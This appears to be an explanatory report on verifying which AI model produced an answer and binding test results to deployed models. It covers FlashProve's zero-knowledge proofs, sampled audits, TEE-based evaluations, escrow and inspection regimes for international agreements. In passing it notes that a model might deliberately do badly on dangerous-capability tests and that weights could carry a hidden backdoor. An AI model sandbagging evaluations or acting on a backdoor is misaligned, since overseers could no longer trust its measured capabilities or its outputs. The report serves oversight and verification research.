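The trace for one answer can contain trillions of operations, so it may seem odd that a file of a few megabytes can vouch for all of them. If the customer simply looked at random entries, a single false one would almost certainly escape. Many proof systems therefore encode the trace first, in a way that spreads each error widely. As a small example, take the two numbers 3 and 5 as the start of a straight line and continue it:

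3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 …

If someone changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes

3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 …

Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the lists differ everywhere except at the first position. If each list has 1,000 entries, a customer who compares one random position has at least a 99.9% chance of noticing the change. Real systems use curves through far more points and must also prove that the encoded numbers obey the model's rules, but their efficiency comes from the same effect.

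### From image classifiers to large language models

Early systems such as zkCNN and Mystique, both from 2021, proved that an image classifier had produced a given output. *ZKTorch* (2025) supports 61 common types of network layer, including those in language models, and its proofs are at least three times smaller than those of these specialised systems. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents a version of DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model and a proof whose size does not grow with the model. Earlier work had often given only a partial demonstration, but in 2026 DeepProve extended end-to-end proofs to every token a model generates in reply to a prompt.

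Speed improved even more than coverage. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* collects published figures, including those from Attestable, a startup that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. The times per token in the table are calculated from each system's published figures.

| System | Model | Hardware | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2025 preprint | Llama-3 8B | One processor core | 150 seconds |
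| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One DGX Spark, a desktop machine | About 51 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 0.019 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | 0.009 seconds |

The hardware and the exact tasks differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. FlashProve's lead over Attestable is also smaller than it looks, because Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion of its weights for each token, while Gemma 4 31B uses all 31 billion. Measured by weights handled per second, the two systems are almost level. noze adds that Attestable labels its results as alpha, but they cover texts of up to 16,000 tokens, about 16 times FlashProve's limit.

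### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released the code for anyone to use. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model whose weights Meta has published. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called a router picks one of 128 experts to process a token, and one further expert processes every token. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of the technical report, explains that FlashProve does the proof work only for experts that ran. It also proves that the router chose correctly without revealing the choice to the customer. FlashProve keeps the weights and intermediate results secret too, but not the model's architecture.

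Most of the figures below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The figures for proving requests one by one come from 孙.

| Step | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
| One-time download for the customer | 6.5 MB |
| Proving requests one by one | 58 seconds each |
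| Proving requests in batches of 24 | About 223 seconds a batch, or 110 tokens a second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

A single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can produce the proofs if the machine also has 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory, because the program loads the weights into the GPU a few layers at a time. Customers do not need a GPU. VerInf's proof for the same model was 93.6 gigabytes, about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's, and took 17.7 hours to check.

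The rate of 110 tokens a second includes the prompt. In the main test, each proof confirmed only the one token that followed the prompt, by showing that the committed model gave it the highest score. 孙 reports that proving every token of a reply took no measurable extra time and gave a rate of about 39 reply tokens a second. The 72-fold figure for ordinary serving compares FlashProve with vLLM processing a finished text in parallel on eight H100s. Writing an answer token by token takes more GPU time, so the multiple for a complete answer is probably below 72.

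Proofs also arrive late, because the provider sends the answer immediately to avoid delay and proves it afterwards on separate machines. If an attacker has altered the answer, the customer may act on it before the check fails, and a secret leaked through an answer cannot be taken back.

The limit of 1,024 tokens rules out most current uses, since a coding agent or a long document can easily need a hundred times as many. FlashProve also proves the computation of a whole-number version of the model, made from public 4-bit weights. If a provider serves the usual floating-point version, it will sometimes return a different token from the one the whole-number version ranks highest, and an honest answer will then fail verification. To avoid this, the provider has to serve the whole-number version.

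### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. These guarantees cover completeness (honest proofs pass), soundness (false statements fail, except with negligible probability) and the zero-knowledge property.

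FlashProve includes two programs for checking proofs. The C++ program is suited to everyday use. The Lean program is slow, but Lean proofs establish that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two programs agreed on every test proof. This is good evidence that the C++ program is correct, but a deliberately malformed proof might still exploit a difference that the tests missed.

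Pogorelec also notes that the protocol exists as a paper, a Lean description and running code, and that the team does not promise that all three agree. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express the intended guarantee, since a computer can verify a proof of the wrong theorem. The program that produces the proofs is not formally verified. An error there could make honest proofs fail or leak information about the weights, but it could not make a sound checker accept a false answer.

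FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to remain secure against quantum computers (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). An archived proof should therefore stay secure longer than an ordinary elliptic-curve signature.

A provider could also use such proofs to document a search that found nothing. Anthropic gives the example of a developer that wants to show, before releasing code, that a particular model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in it. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 would need about two and a half hours for the proofs, though the current limit would split the work into nearly 1,000 requests. A reader would still have to look at the prompts to judge whether the search was serious.

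### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Several designs avoid most of the computation by proving less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider puts the whole trace into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The checker then follows random paths back from the output to the input and asks the provider to open the entries along them. For Llama-2-7B, this reduced the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. A different model produces a trace that differs almost everywhere, so checking a few paths has a good chance of exposing a substitution. A provider that altered only a handful of entries would probably escape detection. The checker also sees the opened values, which a full zero-knowledge proof would hide.

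*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the network separately and links the layers in a chain of hashes, so many machines can work on the proofs for one answer at the same time. Checking all the proofs for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds. An auditor with a small budget can ask for proofs of selected layers only. The saving is proportional to what the auditor leaves out, but the risk also grows in proportion, because nothing constrains the computation in a layer without a proof.

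When the weights are public, the customer can check the work more directly. Most of the computing in a language model consists of multiplying a matrix of weights *W* by a list of numbers *x*. A customer can leave this to a provider and test the result *y* with a secret random list *r*, after working out *rW* once in advance. If *y* is correct, then

*r* · *y* = ( *rW* ) · *x*

For example, if *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *x* is (5, 6) and *r* is (2, 7), then the correct *y* is (17, 39) and *rW* is (23, 32). The test compares *r* · *y*, which is 2 × 17 + 7 × 39 = 307, with *rW* · *x*, which is 23 × 5 + 32 × 6 = 307. If the provider returned (17, 40) instead, *r* · *y* would be 314 and the two values would not match. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, the multiplication takes 100 million steps and the test only about 20,000. *Maverick* (2026) builds a private and verifiable service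 by delegating such multiplications.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds verification to services in which the provider computes on prompts it cannot read. Keeping prompts private takes a lot of computation, but verification then adds little more. On Llama-2-7B, the method was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge system it was compared with, but it gives weaker guarantees.

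| Method | Extra computing for each checked answer | What the checker must see | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | At most about one more run | Weights, prompt, answer | The checker may leak the weights or report falsely |
| Sampled trace | Milliseconds of proving | Prompt, answer, a few internal values | Small changes may escape |
| FlashProve | About 72 to 94 runs | Prompt, answer, architecture | The checking program may contain an error |

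### Proving a random sample of answers

Few customers would pay 72 times the normal price for every answer, so a provider can instead prove which model produced a random sample of its answers. If it does this for a fraction *q* of them, the extra cost is about 72*q* times the cost of serving, and the chance of catching at least one of *n* answers from a substituted model is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, as with random challenges to a data centre's records.

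| Share of answers proved | Addition to serving cost | Substitutions that give a 95% chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 7.2% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.7% | About 30,000 |

A provider that cuts the cost to a tenth can therefore make about ten times as many substitutions before anyone is likely to notice. If an auditor can recompute answers instead, checking 1% of them adds at most about 1% to the cost.

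Even the lowest rate is demanding for a large service. Suppose a company gives a million answers a day and sends 10% of its requests to a cheaper model. An auditor who picks 29 answers at random has a 95% chance of including at least one substituted answer, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Generating the proofs takes as much computation as serving about 2,100 ordinary answers, or 0.2% of the day's traffic, and would occupy one H100 for less than five minutes. If the company diverts only 5% of its requests, the auditor needs 59 proofs for the same chance. In API-TAIL's tests, an audit with 400 requests detected a 5% diversion only 30% of the time. Proofs detect substitution much more reliably because each one establishes whether a particular answer is genuine.

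Sampling gives little protection to a single important answer. An attacker who alters one reply to a bank has a 99% chance of escaping a 1% sample. The bank would need the right to demand a proof of any answer it chooses, and the provider would have to keep the records until that right expired.

Sampling deters a provider only if the penalty is also large enough. If a substitution saves one cent and the auditor checks one answer in 1,000, cheating is profitable unless each discovered case costs the provider more than $10. A refund for the one bad answer would be too small a penalty, but a lost contract would cost the provider far more than $10.

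### Fixing the answers before the draw

The calculation assumes that the answers are final before anyone draws the sample. A provider that knew in advance which requests would be checked could use the genuine model for those alone, and every proof would succeed.

The provider could put the hour's prompts, answers, seeds and model commitments into a Merkle tree and publish the root. The auditor would then pick random positions in the tree, and the provider would have to prove that the committed model produced the answers there. The seeds belong in the tree because a provider that could choose them later might try many until the genuine model reproduced a short answer from the cheaper model.

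A dishonest provider could still fill the tree with genuine answers that it never sent to anyone. To prevent this, each customer should receive a signed receipt with the answer and be able to ask for a Merkle proof that the same answer is in the tree. The receipts also expose a provider that leaves substituted answers out of the tree. If the provider blames a technical fault for failing to prove a chosen answer, the auditor should still count the answer as a failure, because otherwise the provider could claim a fault whenever it had substituted an answer.

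These checks expose some customers' conversations, because FlashProve's checking program needs the prompt and the answer. Customers could avoid this by checking a sample of their own answers and reporting only the results to the auditor.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof connects an answer to a commitment, but the provider may have committed to a model that no auditor tested. The commitment also won't match the root hash in the model's signed manifest, because FlashProve first converts and encodes the weights. An auditor with access to the weights could check the commitment by repeating that conversion and the 39-minute step that follows it. An evaluator without access could ask for proofs during the test. If customers later receive proofs for the same commitment, they know their answers came from the weights the evaluator tested.

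They would still know little about the rest of the configuration. A provider that wants to keep its system prompt secret cannot hand over the full input, so it would need a proof system that accepts a committed prompt instead of a visible one. Filters usually run as separate programs before and after the model, so every proof for the weights W1 would remain valid even if Heron's provider switched the filters off.

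A proof also does not show that the model is safe. If someone hid a backdoor in Heron's weights before the provider committed to them, the provider could still prove that Heron produced every answer the backdoor caused.

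## Connecting test results and safety claims to the model in use

A developer might publish this claim about a hypothetical model, M: "The model now served as M was trained with under 10²⁶ operations and scored below the danger threshold on test T." Test T could measure how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon. A proof that M produced a certain answer establishes very little of this claim.

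The developer could make any one of the claim's five parts false while the other four stay true. It could later assign the name M to a new configuration. It could declare only half of the training data, or train M as declared and then merge in weights from an unrecorded run. It could run T ten times and publish the lowest score, or serve a stronger model than the one it tested.

| Part of the claim | Available evidence | What the overseer must trust | Remaining gap |
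|---|---|---|---|
| "M" means one fixed system | Signed manifest with a root hash, in a public log | Whoever compared the manifest with the actual files | Components that the manifest leaves out |
| The training record is true | Early commitments, re-run segments, attested training | The replay software, or the chip's maker and guardian | Short false stretches between samples; reinforcement learning is mostly out of reach of replays |
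| No undeclared training went into M | Chip counts, computing accounts, interviews | The count of chips and the people who answer | Hidden or rented chips; data written by another model |
| The test run was unaltered and complete | Attested test with a logged transcript | The chip's maker and guardian, and the test's designers | Discarded runs; a model that deliberately does badly |
| Customers reach the tested system | Attested serving, or proofs for a random sample of answers | The chip's maker, or the program that checks proofs | Prompts and filters outside the attested program |

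The training record, the test result and the attestation from the machine in use support a single claim about M only if they all refer to the same root hash, R. The last entry of the training record should link to R, the signed test result should pair R with a score, and the machine that answers a customer should attest that it loaded the model whose root hash is R. If the test result instead contains the hash of a compressed copy, the test and the training record cover different models, even though both are sound.

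### A real claim of this kind

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic made a public statement much like the first half of the claim about M. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure.

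Nobody outside the company can check this. "Most models" is also too vague for a customer or regulator to apply to a particular product, so the claim is unbound in the sense used earlier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points to a clarification that the figure includes training after the main run, such as reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. A checkable version would name each model by its hash. It would also state whether the total includes abandoned runs and the training of any larger model whose answers the product learned from.

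Outsiders can only estimate how much computation went into training a model. Nesov had guessed from hardware and prices that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the announcement, Nesov fit the lower figure by changing assumptions about the number format, how fully the chips were used, and how many tokens the model saw per weight. Since different combinations of these assumptions fit the same prices, outsiders can't tell from such an estimate whether a model falls just above or just below a legal threshold.

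There is some reason to believe the company. IT之家 reports that since June Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for that. But a low figure also makes a developer's training look efficient, and a regulator has only the developer's word for it. AI companies usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, so a useful check would have to confirm that a total is below a limit without revealing the total.

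### Counting the operations

For a standard language model, the main training run takes about six operations for each weight and each token:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of weights the model uses per token, and *D* is the number of training tokens. If M uses 100 billion weights per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, *C* is about 2.1 × 10²⁵. An auditor can take *N* and *D* from the training record and re-run samples to check the record. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, a realistic rate, training M would have taken about 608,000 chip-days.

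To look for undeclared training, the auditor needs what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the overseer verifies the entries, and the developer then shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a violation. In the earlier example, the recorded runs accounted for 620,000 of the cluster's 900,000 chip-days. At full speed, the other 280,000 could have supplied at most 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Even if all of those operations had secretly gone into training M, its total would be about 4.5 × 10²⁵. If the unexplained chips had run twice as fast, as 8-bit arithmetic would allow, the total would be 6.9 × 10²⁵, still below the limit. The auditor can therefore accept this part of the claim without learning what those chips did.

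If the limit were 10²⁵, the same accounts would be too imprecise, because the unexplained chip-days could have been used to train a complete second model above the limit. The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows about every chip, but a developer could have rented others through a subsidiary. Even an exact total may understate a model's capability if the model was trained on a stronger model's answers.

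### Running a test inside protected hardware

A conventional evaluation forces one side to give something up. Either the auditor sends the questions to the developer, which could then train on them, or the developer hands over its weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, avoid this by running the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and linking the result to later use of the model:

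1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. A fresh TEE starts and attests its software and a new public key. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation, then send the encrypted weights and the encrypted test.
3. The TEE hashes everything it received and runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious test code can't interfere with the measurements.
4. The TEE signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, test code and questions to one overall score. The statement goes into a transparency log.
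5. When a customer uses the model, another TEE fetches the statement and loads the weights only if their hash matches. It then signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the test score.

The prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an unprotected GPU. According to the paper's table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU, or 48 times as much in the TEE. The introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches an unprotected processor. Most of the extra cost comes from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect about a fivefold overhead with GPUs that support confidential computing. That estimate was probably too pessimistic, since Asad and Grunseid later measured losses of at most 39% on one newer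 machine.

Reporting only a single score protects the auditor's questions but also hides how the test went. In the prototype, the model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Excluding replies that the program couldn't parse raised this to 57.4%. If the danger threshold were 55%, the scoring rule would determine whether the same run exceeded it. An attestation would confirm that the agreed code produced the score, but somebody would have to read the replies to judge whether the code was sensible.

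Schnabl and colleagues also let a developer test a compressed copy of a model and serve the original, with an attestation that the copy was made from the original. This is risky when testing for dangerous capabilities, because compression may lower the score. The full-precision model answered 58.9% of the MMLU questions correctly, though its context size also differed from the compressed copy's. A regulator should require the developer to test the version it will serve.

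In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google had tried the method on a commercial Gemini Flash Lite model with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and three other organisations. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the test questions, which helps prevent a model from scoring well because it was trained on them. The results are weaker evidence if the developer is deceitful, because the evaluation ran in Google's own cloud and physical access can defeat some of the protections. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers it unclear whether the security assumptions behind TEEs are acceptable for this kind of oversight.

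Each new arrangement of auditors, developers and secret files has also needed its own protocol. *Cove* proposes building these audits from components that can be combined, so that the parties do not have to re-establish the chain of trust each time.

### Hash, transcript and escrow

An August 2026 proposal would make the whole testing process open to later checks. It compares frontier models with operating systems, where outsiders can often rebuild a program from its source and confirm that its hash matches the published one. Frontier models have no such build identity, so readers of a system card can't confirm that the developer tested the system they use or that the published transcript is complete.

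The proposal has three steps:

1. The developer makes an identity hash part of the name of every deployed snapshot, and serves the model deterministically so that others can replay its answers.
2. The tests for the system card run inside a TEE, which makes an unalterable record of the full transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and the attestation.
3. The developer puts a copy with the same hash as the deployed system into escrow, meaning that a third party holds it, on a release schedule fixed in advance. One possible trigger is the point at which public models already exceed the escrowed one on every risk that the developer tracks.

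Until the release, zero-knowledge proofs like FlashProve's could show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

Escrow preserves a copy of M that can still be run if the developer deletes its own, whereas a published hash only identifies M. With the escrowed copy, an investigator could repeat test T in 2029, use better questions, or look for signs that M had deliberately done badly. A developer that expects this has a reason not to falsify the original result.

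The delay is also the main weakness, because M may have served customers for years before the evidence of a false claim becomes public. The escrow agent would hold files worth stealing, and to recreate the tested configuration it would need the system prompt, filters and serving software as well as the weights. A developer that could choose the release date could postpone release indefinitely, so outsiders must be able to judge whether the condition for release has been met.

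### What the developer left out

Completeness is the hardest part of the claim to verify, because a file, a signature or a proof can only provide evidence of something that exists. Suppose M's score on T varies from run to run and falls below the threshold one time in five. A developer that runs the test ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of getting at least one such score, and the attestation for that run will be genuine even if the other runs are not reported.

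The auditor can detect this from the log if the TEE has to register each test before running it. The entry would contain a serial number and the hashes of the model and the test, and the auditor could demand an explanation for every number without a result. Secret questions also help. In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor has to supply the encrypted test to each new TEE, so the developer can't rehearse with the real questions, though it can still practise on similar public ones.

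An auditor with a complete set of tests on M would still learn nothing about a second model that the developer uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a whole company, including its internal use of AI, instead of single products. To establish that nothing is missing, an auditor needs a total that the developer doesn't control, such as the number of chips a manufacturer sold to the developer or the number of tests in an independent log. The auditor can then subtract what the developer disclosed and ask about the rest.

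Confidentiality can also leave gaps in the published evidence. The evaluation organisation METR received extensive access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they must still rely on METR's judgment of it.

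Anthropic plans a more permanent arrangement. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports its own figures on how it divides its computing, the company promises to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators would be well placed to notice an unrecorded run or a discarded test, provided the company cannot choose which of their findings become public.

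### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence each audit justifies. The last column of this table is an inference from what auditors at each level have to rule out.

| Level | Description | Use of identity checks and training proofs |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI | A fixed identifier ties the findings to one system, but the auditor largely accepts the company's account of training |
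| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a view of the whole company; the near-term goal for leading developers | The auditor compares the training record with computing accounts and interviews |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage; not yet feasible | Tamper-evident records, partial re-runs and regular checks of the served system |
| AAL-4 | Rules out materially significant deception; not yet feasible | Proofs or hardware that the developer can't defeat, plus strong evidence of completeness |

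A published hash is useful even in an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. With the component lists described earlier, a monitoring program could mark the findings as lapsed as soon as a hash changed. Training proofs matter mainly at the upper levels, where the auditor no longer accepts the developer's account.

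Auditors at the lower levels can learn a good deal from people. Brundage and colleagues list staff interviews, governance records and compute allocation among the information auditors should receive. An engineer may remember a run the company abandoned in May, or know that a colleague repeated a test until the score improved. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for a wide range of claims, and note that they have strong precedents.

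Human testimony and technical records are more useful together than apart. A whistleblower's story about a secret run could be mistaken or malicious, but an auditor can use it to decide which weeks of the chip register to examine. The auditor can also use an unexplained gap in the register to decide whom to interview. Combining the two will be less useful if AI agents do most of the work, since fewer employees will know what happened.

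Software could take over some of the reading. *Auditor in a box* proposes running an open-source language model inside a TEE, where it could repeatedly check a company's internal practice on behalf of an outside auditor. The company and the auditor could inspect the model and its instructions in advance, but they would still have to agree on what happens when the model makes a mistake.

### Limits agreed between rivals

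Verification becomes harder when each party would gain by cheating. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's trend in pretraining loss, a model's loss on text at the end of its main training run. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on this and other measures, with each committing not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own trend.

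A rival would find it hard to check loss from outside, because loss is measured on a raw checkpoint that customers never use. The zkLLMPoT system described earlier could in principle prove a committed checkpoint's score on texts that the rival chose, but it could not prove that the company had no better checkpoint. As Kaplan points out, loss also does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, so a company could respect the limit and still make its model considerably better at writing code or solving scientific problems.

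States face the same difficulty, with more resources on each side. IFP reports that in July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat, and examine what inspectors could do about it:

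| Goal | Method | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Find the AI chips | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible immediately, with access to data centres |
| Find the AI chips | Chips attest their own location | Probably needs better protection against tampering |
| Rule out a large training run | Re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust | "A tall order" |
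| Rule out a large training run | Restrict the network links between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Rule out a large training run | Identify the work from power use and similar measurements | Probably difficult if a state tries to disguise it |
| Confirm that an evaluation is authentic | Run it in a TEE and match the deployed model | Simple versions soon, though current chips may not resist a state |

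Inspectors would follow chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, since a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Small sites matter too, because a state trying to evade a ban could link many clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each into one large training run.

Restricting the network links of chips that serve a model would make training with them much less efficient. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights, while chips that serve a model mainly receive and send text. For a model with 100 billion weights, a full set of updates in 16-bit numbers takes up 200 gigabytes, while a million tokens of text take up only about 2 megabytes. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. Such a group could serve a model but could hardly take part in a larger training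 run. The difference in communication between training and serving will shrink if researchers find ways to train with less communication.

Most of the methods they examine need years of further research. They still judge that many agreements could probably be verified even at short notice, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For this to work, governments would have to allow a degree of access that they would normally refuse.

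AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) extends this reasoning to the inspection of whole labs. Under its plan, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, and could question employees. To look for hidden projects, they would compare chip makers' sales records with the declared chips, then examine satellite images and electricity use.

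This would cover reinforcement learning and other work that current training proofs can't handle. It would also solve a problem raised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that an inspector standing next to a computer learns almost nothing about its computations without special tools. But the company under inspection would supply the logs, and a hostile government could order it to falsify them.

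The larger objection is that inspections could expose companies' secrets. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's public report because the evidence could help other developers, and whole-lab inspection would show a rival government much more. AI Frontiers replies that states can steal these secrets anyway, by hacking or by bribing employees. If so, inspections would reveal little that rival governments couldn't already get. But if companies can improve their security enough to keep their methods secret, privacy-preserving technology is worth waiting for.

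Anthropic's statement about its training also affects these plans. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about 289 days for 10²⁶ operations, but only 29 days for 10²⁵. If a dangerous model takes less compute to train, inspectors can tolerate fewer missing chips. backslashN called the news very bad for most proposed agreements based on monitoring compute. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Nesov estimated that a model as capable as the first Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with methods developed since.

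### Whether to verify inference first

David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if a treaty to pause training came into force now, governments would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would let the data centres reopen. In late 2026, people in the field disagreed about which kind of verification to build first.

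Inference-only verification would establish that monitored chips do nothing but run permitted models. Training verification would check that new training stays within agreed limits. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) reports growing interest in starting with inference. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, also recommends starting there.

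The technical case for checking models in use is strong. Once the weights and serving software are frozen, an inspector can reproduce any answer with little input and computing. A large training run would need at least a million times as much of both, so it would be difficult to disguise as ordinary service. The inspector can also ignore most of what makes training hard to verify, such as secret data and constantly changing code. A reply in the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests auditing finished models until training checks are ready.

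*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes measures that could enforce a pause in AI training. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that nobody can accumulate new weights. Another is to recompute outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data. The second measure is aimed at reinforcement learning, where a developer could otherwise generate a model's training answers on monitored chips and smuggle them to a hidden site. The article estimates that either measure would probably make training with current methods infeasible, and that finding a way around them would take at least a year unless AI greatly accelerated the research.

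These measures are still far from ready. In an initial test by Amodo Design, a developer of verification technology, provably wiping one rack of equipment took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping the storage drives outside the racks might solve the problem of untouched data, but wiping would still have to be hundreds of times faster.

Lui warns against staking most technical and political effort on inference, but does not oppose work on it. Inference-only checks suit a complete pause on training, but offer nothing to governments that want to permit training below a limit or only for certain purposes. A pause would also leave large numbers of chips idle or restricted to inference. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) cites a related criticism by Tom Davidson, who calls this computing power "dry tinder" because developers could quickly redirect it to building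 stronger AI if an agreement collapsed.

The two kinds of verification use much of the same equipment. In MIRI's design, network taps record enough to identify every pass through a model, whether the chips are training it or serving it. The taps, the isolated checking rooms described earlier and the inspectors' software would therefore still be useful if negotiators later decided to allow some training.

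The expected timelines are a reason to develop both inference checks and training checks now. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that inference measures might take about a year to install and remain effective for another, which would give governments roughly two years to prepare something better. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their zero-knowledge training checks to need about three years to reach even a deployable proof of concept. Governments could reasonably deploy inference checks first, but if researchers wait until then to start on training checks, the pause may become unenforceable before a replacement is ready.

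## What standards bodies and universities would need to do

An inspector, a customer and a developer can compare a model's identity only if they all compute it the same way. Companies and small research groups designed most of the methods described so far, each for its own purpose, and the results are often incompatible. For example, nobody can directly compare FlashProve's commitment to a set of weights with the root hash in a signed manifest. Standards bodies could agree on common rules, and universities could develop and attack the methods that are not yet ready to standardize. Companies have already done part of both jobs.

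### The case for common standards

Even the choice of chunk size changes a file's hash, so a regulator that received identifiers from ten developers, each with its own rules, would need ten programs to check them. Training records have the same problem. If one developer counts abandoned runs in its total computing and another leaves them out, an auditor cannot compare the two figures.

Competitors also have reason to refuse a format that one of them controls, because the owner could change it to suit its own products. A government would be even less willing to depend on a foreign developer's software. Formal standards bodies reduce this problem by giving many parties a say in each change.

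The history of model signing only partly supports this argument. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release of the signing tool after about a year of work, led by staff of Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The signature format followed two months later, and Maruseac and colleagues also thanked contributors from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and IBM. Rivals therefore agreed on a format without waiting for a formal standards body, but they did so at the OpenSSF, an industry body that none of them owns.

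Formal bodies can add legal standing and independent testing. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, cites FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic products. NIST has run a programme to check products against the standard since 1995, and Taylor credits it with building the market for trustworthy cryptographic products. Taylor, who set up NIST's AI safety centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants federal agencies to demand similar evidence when they buy AI systems. On this model, companies can write the first version of a format, and a standards body can then make it stable enough to cite in a contract or law.

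### Adopted standards and drafts

The documents closest to this subject differ greatly in status:

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| IETF, RFC 9943 | Proposed Standard since June 2026 | Logging signed statements about any supply chain |
| CEN-CENELEC, EN 18286 | Adopted in July 2026, in force since 14 October | A provider's quality management |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in June 2026 | Logging events in AI systems |
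| CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18229-1 | Out for comment in June 2026 | European counterpart of ISO/IEC 24970 |
| NIST AI 300-1 | First public draft in July 2026 | Public documentation of models and datasets |
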